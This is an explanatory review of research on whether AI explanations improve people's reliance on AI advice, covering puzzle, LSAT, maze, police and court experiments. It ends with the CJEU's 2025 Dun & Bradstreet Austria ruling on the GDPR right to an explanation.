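### Visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen et al.) separates the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved puzzles by choosing which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes. Each student chose an answer, could revise it after seeing the AI's answer, and could revise it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles.

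| | Before the AI's answer | After the answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. The explanation was no more helpful when the AI was wrong. When students had first disagreed with a wrong answer, 33.7% of their choices were correct both before and after they saw the explanation. When they had first disagreed with a right answer, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, which may be due to chance.

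The students' initial confidence mattered more. Those least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's conflicting answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. This pattern helps only if people are more confident when their answers are right.

The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students, who each solved ten difficult puzzles. Cohen and colleagues picked the puzzles so that the AI was right about six of them. Students without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no form of support did significantly better than the AI's answer alone. Two of these groups had similar overall scores but differed in how often they were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The accuracy identity, with p = 0.6, shows how these two rates combine. Students given the written explanation solved 84.2% of the puzzles the AI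 got right and 16.2% of those it got wrong, so their overall score was 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2 = 57.0%.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Fixed rule | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

The students with written explanations followed more good advice but corrected less than half as many errors as the other group. If each group kept behaving as it did here with a more accurate AI, the students with written explanations would do better overall once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time.

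The last row shows the calculated result of applying a fixed rule to the answers of students who saw the probabilities. The rule takes the AI's answer when the most probable option leads the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. It corrects slightly fewer errors than the students did but still gains nine points, because it rejects good advice far less often. The students saw the same probabilities and could have applied the rule themselves.

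The comparison between displays is weak, though. The differences in error recovery and in agreement were not statistically significant. The written explanations came from Claude and the probabilities from DCNet, and the group that saw only answers got half from each model. Cohen and colleagues also selected the ten puzzles separately for each condition, so that six of the ten answers shown were right. One group may have had easier puzzles, or a model whose mistakes were easier to spot.

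### Logic questions

The third experiment had a very different result. Four groups of 20 students answered ten LSAT questions with access to ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
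| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with the answer alone, the language model's explanations raised agreement with correct advice by 26.7 points and error recovery by 20 points. With the identity's weights of 0.6 and 0.4, these increases contribute 16 and 8 points to the 24-point gain. Two thirds of the gain came from students accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected, and one third came from catching errors.

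Only this group beat the model's own 60%. The experiment had no group without AI, so it does not strictly demonstrate complementary performance. But if the students could have done as well alone, seeing a bare answer must have lowered their score by 24 points, which is hardly plausible.

The students' advantage over the model depends on how often the model is wrong. Students who followed 89.2% of right answers and corrected 47.5% of wrong ones would score lower than any model that was right more than about 81% of the time. ChatGPT-5 scored only 60% because Cohen and colleagues chose questions that were hard for it, and newer models make fewer mistakes.

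The result for error recovery is also less certain than the result for accuracy. The paper reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for both outcomes, and at least one is probably a copying error. The percentages imply that the four groups, in the order of the table, corrected 22, 38, 29 and 28 of their 80 wrong answers each. A chi-squared test on these counts gives about 7.0 (p ≈ 0.07), while the same test on accuracy gives about 33. This test is only a rough guide because it treats all of a student's answers as independent, but the results suggest that the reported statistic belongs to accuracy.

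Surprisingly, a language model's explanations helped more than an expert's, perhaps because of what they covered. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer option and showed its text unedited. The expert explanations came from the 2021 study, in which the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option. A student who received one of those with a wrong answer read a case designed to sound convincing, whereas a student with the language model's comments could compare all four options. A fair comparison of the language model and the expert would give both explanations the same coverage.

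Other evidence on LSAT questions is less encouraging. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two such questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. They tested adding a warning to check the advice, highlighting the words the model generated with low confidence, and giving its reasoning without the final answer. These changes made people rely less on wrong advice, but generally made them rely less on good advice too. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. A result from 20 students per group needs replication before anyone designs a system around it.

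### Stories that persuade

Language models can turn a table of facts into a fluent story about why someone probably earns a high salary. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such stories on 320 people, in eight groups of 40. Four groups judged whether people earned more than a certain income, and the other four judged whether students would pass a class. Participants saw the facts and GPT-4o's prediction, with either no explanation or one written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. They learned the right answer after each of their 20 decisions.

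Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected persuasive explanations to reduce it. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on reliance, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting. These explanations also slowed people down.

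More reliance on an AI that is usually right ought to raise accuracy. With two possible answers, if people follow d percentage points more of both its right and its wrong advice, accuracy changes by:

p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

For an AI that is right 70% of the time, five points of additional reliance should bring two more right decisions in 100. For accuracy to stay the same, reliance on wrong advice would have to rise 2.3 times as much as reliance on right advice. An exploratory analysis points in that direction, since reliance on wrong advice rose at least as much as reliance on right advice. But a gain of two points could easily go undetected in groups of 40, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from the stories.

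*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that language models' reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards also made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Sources and contradictions

Some features of a language model's response do help people catch its errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious model called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its response came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table applies the accuracy identity with p = 0.5.

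| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what participants already believed. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources had the effect that explanations are supposed to have, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones.

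Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better model, showing both would produce higher average accuracy than showing sources alone, provided the model was right more than about 57% of the time. Most current models would be on ordinary questions, so a designer who cares only about average accuracy might include both, while one who worries most about the rare serious error might leave the explanation out.

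The links helped even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't use them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's references.

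Contradictions had a similar effect. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for instance, put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so simple arithmetic shows that the share is only about half. People still followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance, and the three questions may differ from the other nine in other ways.

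*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who noticed a flaw in a model's reasoning trusted it much less, but those who missed the flaw trusted it about as much as they trusted sound reasoning. Trust depended most on whether people agreed with the model's answer.

### Can the person check the answer?

One proposed reason for these mixed results is that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. If an AI says only that a large maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the path, the person only has to follow it and see that it crosses no walls. Similarly, some hard mathematical problems take very long to solve, but their solutions are quick to check.

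Most explanations don't allow such a check. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the words "special effects wowed me", the highlight is accurate, but the reviewer may still have hated the film. The AI can also be right for a bad reason, and the person may then reject a correct answer. And nobody can verify a forecast of whether a prisoner will reoffend, because the facts available today don't settle it.

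Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone (complementary performance). This also happened in three of the other 24 tests, but people in those tests did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

On this account, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If a model finds a path through the maze by some unknown method and then draws it, the drawing proves that the path exists, even though it doesn't show how the model found it. A complete list of a model's thousands of numerical weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a doctor treating one patient.

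A perfect check still has limited value if the person cannot solve the problem herself. If she accepts every right answer, rejects every wrong one and then works alone with accuracy h, then:

team accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers people can check perfectly. It would raise one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. In the puzzle experiment, students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. At that rate, even students who spotted every wrong answer would have corrected only about a quarter of them, for an overall accuracy of about 70%. The low error recovery with written explanations may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of the puzzles as well as to students missing the AI's mistakes.

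The account fits Kim and colleagues' results, since readers can check an answer against a source or notice that two numbers contradict it. It also explains why the stories about incomes were useless, since no participant could verify them. The logic questions are harder to reconcile with it. Fok and Weld classify the 2021 LSAT arguments as offering no verification, yet ChatGPT-5's comments on the same type of question helped a great deal. Another of their examples may explain the difference. If an AI claims that one of three exits has the shortest path, drawing only that path does little to prove the claim, but drawing the shortest path to each exit would let people compare them. Comments on all four options may likewise help people compare the answers.

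Anyone can decide after an experiment that an explanation that helped people must have been verifiable, so the account needs a measure of verifiability that does not depend on whether the explanation helped. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring directly whether a justification helps people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. This is useful for comparing explanations, but it does not identify which feature of the text causes the effect.

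### Is checking worth the effort?

People may also skip a check that they could perform. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks if

q × B > c

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is the value of correcting an error and c is the effort of checking. With an AI that is wrong one time in five and a reward of 50 cents, a check is worth 10 cents on average. With a reward of one cent, it is worth a fifth of a cent, and most people would sensibly take the AI's word.

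Five experiments with 731 people tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, the drawn path did not reduce over-reliance. In large ones, where solving the maze alone takes much longer, it did. The researchers had predicted a benefit in medium mazes too.
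- When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), people accepted as many wrong answers as when they saw only the answer.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- When a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, people accepted fewer wrong answers.

The written directions failed because tracing them through the maze takes effort. They contain the same information as the drawing and allow the same check, so neither information nor verifiability explains the difference. Claude's written explanations of the visual puzzles probably failed for a similar reason, since students had to translate sentences about shapes back into the grid. Effort also explains why so few of Kim and colleagues' participants used the links. Those who did spent about a minute longer on the question.

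An explanation can be quick to read without being quick to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI had extracted facts correctly from documents. Some had the full document, some had the passages that a search tool considered most relevant, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the claim. People with the passages were faster than those with the full document and about as accurate. Those with the explanations were also fast, but they relied on them too much and were less accurate. Passages make the answer easier to check, whereas an explanation gives the reader a second opinion to accept or check.

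Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations rarely help with reading tasks because reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. The logic questions are again an exception, since ChatGPT-5's comments helped people with them. Perhaps most of the effort in an LSAT question goes into eliminating four options, and the comments reduced that effort, but Cohen and colleagues report no measure of time or effort that would show this.

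The maze experiments also made checking unusually reliable because, by design, every wrong answer came with a visible fault. A real system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Language models' explanations often omit what influenced the answer, so the fault may not appear in the text.

When checking takes a lot of time or effort, following wrong advice can be reasonable. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she follows the AI when it is wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance, although she made the best choice with what she knew. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person. On that definition, a designer should judge an explanation by whether it helps people choose which cases to check, rather than making them check everything.

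### Does the explanation add information?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from what a perfect reasoner could do. Let X be the facts of a case, Ŷ the AI's prediction and Z the explanation, and let R be the best average result that anyone could achieve with the information listed. A program computes Z from X and Ŷ, so the explanation contains nothing that was not already there:

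R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An ideal reasoner who sees the whole case gains nothing from an explanation. Real people can gain, but only if they have failed to use something in the facts and the explanation states it or helps them find it. Researchers might therefore predict whether an explanation will work by measuring how well people decide without it, then calculating how much better an ideal reasoner could do with both those decisions and the explanation.

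Guo and colleagues applied this to Bansal and colleagues' review data and to an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews. For beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgments had missed, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, so explanations could add much more there. Highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

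However, highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so they must have helped in some other way. They may have made people read more closely or trust the AI more. Since the AI was far better than its users at this task, trusting it more would have been enough to make them more accurate.

The account fits the results for probabilities in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. For the visual puzzles, DCNet often spread its probabilities over several options, so students could see when its answer was uncertain, and the group that saw the probabilities had the highest error recovery. For the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Its probabilities therefore carried little information about its errors, and students who saw them did no better than those who saw only the answer.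 The account also fits the results for the stories about incomes, because these repeated facts that participants already had.

Guo and colleagues reject the view that an explanation must let people verify the answer. A notice that the AI is often wrong about a certain kind of case doesn't let an expert verify its answer, but it may lead her to rely on her own knowledge when that is better than the AI's. Fok and Weld could reply that such a notice only helps people choose whom to believe, and that the expert will still miss errors in cases where the AI is usually right.

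The theory is weak on how people use the information they get. It allows for explanations that "unlock" facts people had overlooked, but it cannot predict that a drawn path will do this and written directions will not, or that people will look harder for 50 cents. It is better at ruling out hopeless experiments in advance. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing a small group without explanations to find out what they get wrong, then choosing the explanation that contains most of what they missed.

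## Whether explanations raise trust among citizens, police officers and litigants

Unlike the reasoning tests, studies of AI in public services seldom have known right answers. The researchers mostly ask citizens, police officers or litigants how much they trust a system, and sometimes whether they would follow its advice. If an explanation raises trust in one of these studies, it may have helped people recognise good advice, or it may have made them more willing to accept any advice.

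### Citizens who report online fraud

The Dutch police's intake software for online trade fraud advises the user either to file a report or to do something else, such as contact a legal help desk. According to the *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, users can always ignore this advice, and the police process every report whatever the software advised.

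*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) presents two experiments with a mock version of this tool and representative samples of citizens. Participants went through the steps of reporting a fraud, received a recommendation with or without an explanation, and then chose whether to file the report. The experiments covered four kinds of explanation. The table gives simplified examples for someone the tool advises not to file.

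| Kind | What it explains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | How the system arrives at its advice | The software compares your answers with the police's criteria for fraud. |
| Rationale | Why it gave this advice | You have not waited long enough for the delivery. |
| Combined | Both | Both sentences above. |
| Directive | What the person can do to get the result she wants | If nothing has arrived in a week, come back and file a report. |

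The first experiment, with 717 people, tested the procedural, rationale and combined explanations. All three raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues call the increase major and the variation between the three kinds limited in *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, a summary of the same research. In the second experiment, with 1,005 people, adding a directive explanation had a limited but real effect. The researchers suggest that citizens may trust a recommendation more because they see the government making an effort to explain it, regardless of what the explanation contains.

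Every participant saw the same recommendation, which makes the comparison between explanations fair. But because the quality of the advice didn't vary, the experiments cannot show whether explanations raise trust more when the advice is good. Participants also had no other explanation to compare theirs with. Someone who reads only that the software has compared her answers with the police's criteria may not notice that this doesn't tell her why it advised against filing.

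### Changing the advice in the real tool

An early account of this research, Utrecht University's January 2021 news item *Increasing trust in the police*, describes a larger difference between the kinds of explanation. In it, Esther Nieuwenhuizen reports that giving the reason for the specific decision raised trust substantially, while information about how the algorithm worked had only a small positive effect. The police asked her to put this into practice. She rewrote every message in which the real tool advises against filing so that it gives a reason, such as that the police system lists the webshop as trustworthy or that the buyer has not waited long enough.

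Before she made these changes, 72% of the people whom the tool advised not to report filed a report anyway. In the experiment, 9.4% of the participants who received a reason did so. The news item presents the difference as a reduction that the new messages could achieve, but the real users believed that someone had cheated them out of their money, while the participants had lost nothing and gave up nothing by following the advice. A fair test would compare real users before and after the change.

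It is also unclear how far the police should want the 72% to fall. If most of these people were mistaken about the fraud, fewer reports would save everybody time. But a shop that the police list as trustworthy may have recently started cheating its customers, and the police most need reports from its first victims. A convincing message might persuade those victims not to report the fraud.

A rationale and a general description of the software may produce similar trust but differ greatly in how well they help someone challenge a decision. A victim who learns that the police consider the shop trustworthy can reply that the shop has changed hands, while the general description gives her no specific claim to dispute.

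### Publishing an algorithm or explaining its decision

Governments can also be transparent by giving outsiders access to an algorithm, such as by publishing its code. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared access with explanation in two imaginary cases: a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation affected trust more than access did, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human official as well as the algorithm. But the effects were not robust across the two cases, so a result from visa applications may not hold for fraud investigations.

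Access understandably has a weaker effect, since few visa applicants will read code. It is no less valuable for that, because outside auditors need it to check the rules. Nieuwenhuizen argues in her doctoral thesis, summarised in Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, that public organisations often improve their algorithms when they have to open them to inspection, which can indirectly increase trust. Such trust is better founded than trust that depends on how a message is worded.

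### Police officers and their own judgment

Police officers have training and experience in the decisions that AI helps them make, whereas few citizens know when a late parcel counts as fraud. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested whether explanations affect officers' trust. In the study, 124 Dutch officers received up to three scenarios: a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each one, the officer had to go to one of two locations to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended a location.

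The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location their professional judgment would favour. For the cash machine, they favoured the location near the motorway, because these robbers nearly always escape in fast cars. The AI recommended either that location or the other one, with or without a reason. The reason given for the motorway location was that robbers often flee by motorway, and the reason for the other was that going there would keep the robbers out of the neighbouring town. The table shows the officers' average trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7.

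| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against the officers' judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice that matched their judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Advice that matched the officers' own views scored about 0.38 points higher (p = 0.003). Explanations added 0.13 points, which was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40). They may still have a modest benefit, and the averages suggest it would be limited to advice the officers disagreed with, though that pattern was not significant either. Such a pattern would make sense, because an officer who already expects robbers to take the motorway learns nothing when the AI gives her the same reason.

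Selten and colleagues interpret the preference for matching advice as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But some of this preference may be reasonable. Suppose an officer and an AI each choose the better of two locations 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the probability that the AI is right is:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

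When the officer and the AI disagree, the AI's advice has only a 50% chance of being right, so advice that matches the officer's own view deserves more trust. This reasoning fails if the officer and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when the AI has learned from records that reflect officers' habits. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the advice is right, and neither will correct the other's mistakes.

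The conclusion that officers also follow matching advice rests on indirect evidence. Officers who trusted a recommendation one point more had about 28% higher odds of following it (p = 0.045). Following the advice also doesn't show reliance on the AI if the officer would have gone to the same place anyway. The study originally included a group that received no recommendation, which could have shown where officers go unaided, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because they couldn't use it to test their hypotheses.

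The contrast with the citizens may come from expertise, since people with firm opinions have less use for someone else's reasons. It may also come from the smaller sample, or from the outcome, because the citizens received their explanations with a decision about their own complaint.

### Choosing where to patrol

A later study of policing did include wrong advice, in four of its eight rounds. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *"Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system"*, recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people. In each round, participants read notes from an imaginary investigation and chose an area to patrol. They then saw a mock AI's choice and made a final choice. Depending on the group, the AI's choice came with no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one or both.

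No form of explanation led to more appropriate trust or better decisions. On average, the retired officers chose the right area in about four rounds and the lay people in about three. On a scale from −100 to 100, officers who saw text and visuals together reported an average trust of 61, compared with 41 for the other officers. With only 12 officers spread over four conditions, one or two unusually trusting officers could have produced this difference. Among the lay people, explanations had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.48), although they found the visual and combined versions more useful than no explanation. Twelve lay people wrote that they went along with the AI when an explanation was hard to follow.

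The design gave explanations little chance to help. The researchers classified the AI as highly trustworthy in the four rounds when it had good data about the location, but it was right in only two of them, the same number as in the other four. Even a careful reader could not have used data quality to tell when the AI was wrong. The notes offered a better clue, since they pointed to the right area in all four rounds in which the reader supposedly knew the district well and in only one of the other four. Anyone who followed the notes in the familiar districts and the AI elsewhere would have been right in six of the eight rounds.

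The quotation in the study's title comes from the retired officers' comments and describes distrust that may be deserved. Predictive policing can send officers back to the same districts because earlier patrols recorded more crime there, regardless of the actual crime rates, so a person who trusts such a system less after reading a clear explanation has probably understood how it works.

### Rulings that go against a litigant

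In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study of how people react when they lose in court. According to the press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with AI assistance. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

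*What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), makes a similar distinction. Process-based explanations cover how an organisation governs the design and use of its system, and outcome-based explanations cover what happened in a particular decision.

Both kinds of explanation raised trust. Cognitive trust is confidence that the process is reliable, and affective trust is emotional confidence in it. All scores in the table are on seven-point scales.

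| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

These changes are large, but explanations only moved cognitive trust from clear distrust to roughly neutral, around the midpoint of 4 on the seven-point scale. Affective trust stayed below the midpoint, and people who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing. The press release's headline, that people trust such decisions if someone explains them, therefore goes too far.

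The researchers attribute the increase in trust to procedural fairness, which is how fair people consider the way an authority reaches and communicates a decision, rather than the decision itself. Respect was the strongest factor and accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. These figures call for some caution because the experiment varied the explanations but only measured how respected participants felt, and a person who trusts a court for some other reason may also feel that it respects her.

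Other research suggests that people care about more than respect. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, mainly because they expect human judges to be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether an AI would let them state their case or understand their point of view mattered less. The Dublin study examined why explanations raise trust, while Chen and colleagues examined why people prefer human judges. Together, the findings suggest that a litigant wants the court both to treat her with respect and to get the answer right, and an explanation can show respect without making the answer more accurate.

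### Respect or reassurance?

One can read these results favourably. People who lose a case or can't get the police to act have good reason to want an explanation, even if it changes nothing. By giving one, the authority acknowledges that the decision matters to them and that it owes them an account of it. Fewer appeals can also be good for the people who don't appeal. A litigant who learns that she missed a legal deadline may avoid months of waiting and a lawyer's bill.

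A less favourable reading is that explanations calm people whatever they contain. The court study supports this to some extent. The process explanation described only how the AI worked in general, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for the explanation of the recommendation itself. The police experiments also fit this reading, since procedural explanations raised trust there too. A general description may persuade people that the system is usually reliable, which is a fair reason to appeal less often, but a litigant can't learn from it whether the system made a mistake in her case.

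Both readings can be true, because feeling respected may be what makes people stop looking for errors. Whether the respect is real therefore matters a great deal. A litigant is right to feel taken seriously if an official has read her file and written down the reasons for the decision. But she may feel the same when software adds a courteous paragraph to every refusal and nobody has looked at her case, like the traveller who read a ready-made reply to hotel complaints.

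Reassuring people about a wrong decision is most dangerous where their complaints are the main way to discover mistakes. A wrong ruling usually stands if nobody appeals, whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may still notice the mistake when the patient gets worse. Police officers seem harder to reassure, at least when the advice conflicts with their experience. Citizens and litigants often have no such experience to compare a decision with.

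Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people affected by a decision need to know the system's purpose and the norms and values behind its use, as well as how it processes their data. A litigant who knew this could object to the use of AI for her kind of case, even if the system had applied its rules correctly. Such an explanation might well raise trust less than a reassuring one, and a court that chose its explanations by trust scores would then reject it.

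### How to tell whether trust is deserved

The test suggested earlier for webshop fraud, with closed cases and software that is sometimes wrong, could also separate these two readings. The useful effect of an explanation is how much it widens the gap between right and wrong advice:

useful effect = (right advice followed − wrong advice followed, with the explanation) − (the same difference without it)

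The figures in this table are invented.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Average, if half the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Explanation B | 75% | 40% | 57.5% |

Explanation A has a useful effect of zero because the gap stays at five points, while Explanation B has a useful effect of 30 points. Researchers who gave everyone the same recommendation, or reported only the average, could easily recommend A and conclude that B doesn't work. The same calculation works with trust ratings instead of percentages.

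The experiment should also include an empty explanation, such as a statement that the system has carefully considered the user's answers. If this raises trust as much as a real reason does, people are responding to being given an explanation, whatever it says. Researchers could then ask participants which fact they would dispute if they disagreed with the decision, to see whether they had learned anything they could use.

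For courts, the number of appeals is as ambiguous a measure as average trust. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unfavourable rulings are wrong, and half of the losing litigants appeal when they receive no explanation. Two different explanations could each cut the number of appeals from 500 to 400.

| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against right rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 |
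| Reassuring explanation | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Informative explanation | 60 | 340 | 400 |

If the appeal court always decides correctly, the reassuring explanation leaves ten more errors uncorrected than no explanation, and the informative one leaves ten fewer. The success rate of appeals stays at 10% with the first and rises to 15% with the second. The success rate alone is not enough to judge an explanation, because it would also rise if an explanation discouraged most hopeless appeals and a few justified ones. Researchers would also need to count successful appeals per 1,000 rulings. To find the errors that nobody appealed, independent lawyers would have to review a random sample of the rulings that litigants accepted.

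Nobody appears to have collected data on this in Britain. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them. Existing evaluations look at the experience of the tools' operators, and rely on the operators' own estimates of time saved and their satisfaction with the output.

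The Dutch police are better placed to measure these effects, but their data have a similar gap. Because they process every report, they can find out how many of the people who ignored the tool's advice had really been defrauded. They don't learn this about the people who followed the advice and didn't file a report. If they phoned a random sample of these people a few weeks later and asked whether the parcel had arrived, they could estimate how many victims the new messages had discouraged from reporting a crime.

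## The legal right to an explanation after a refused phone contract

In the Dublin experiment, people who received an explanation were less inclined to appeal, but European law gives people a right to an explanation to help them challenge a decision. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court documents call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments.

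CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The company had already sent her a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy protected the rest of the information. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, and the ruling became final. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK nothing new, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the company had done enough.

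CK went to court again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

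There was good reason to check the assessment behind the refusal. According to that assessment, CK could not pay €10 a month, yet the score the company had sent her showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, what she was entitled to know. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

### What the Court requires

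Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) compared this phrase in several languages. Where the English version has "meaningful", the Dutch word means "useful", the Romanian "relevant" and the Spanish "important". The English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

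The CJEU gave more weight to the purpose of the right. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person state her view of an automated decision and contest it, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The court therefore recognised a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right, because only its preamble explicitly mentions explanation (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*).

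The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that she understands which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard, because most people could not follow it. Somebody may still need the formula on the expert's list to check whether an explanation is true. A company can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated.

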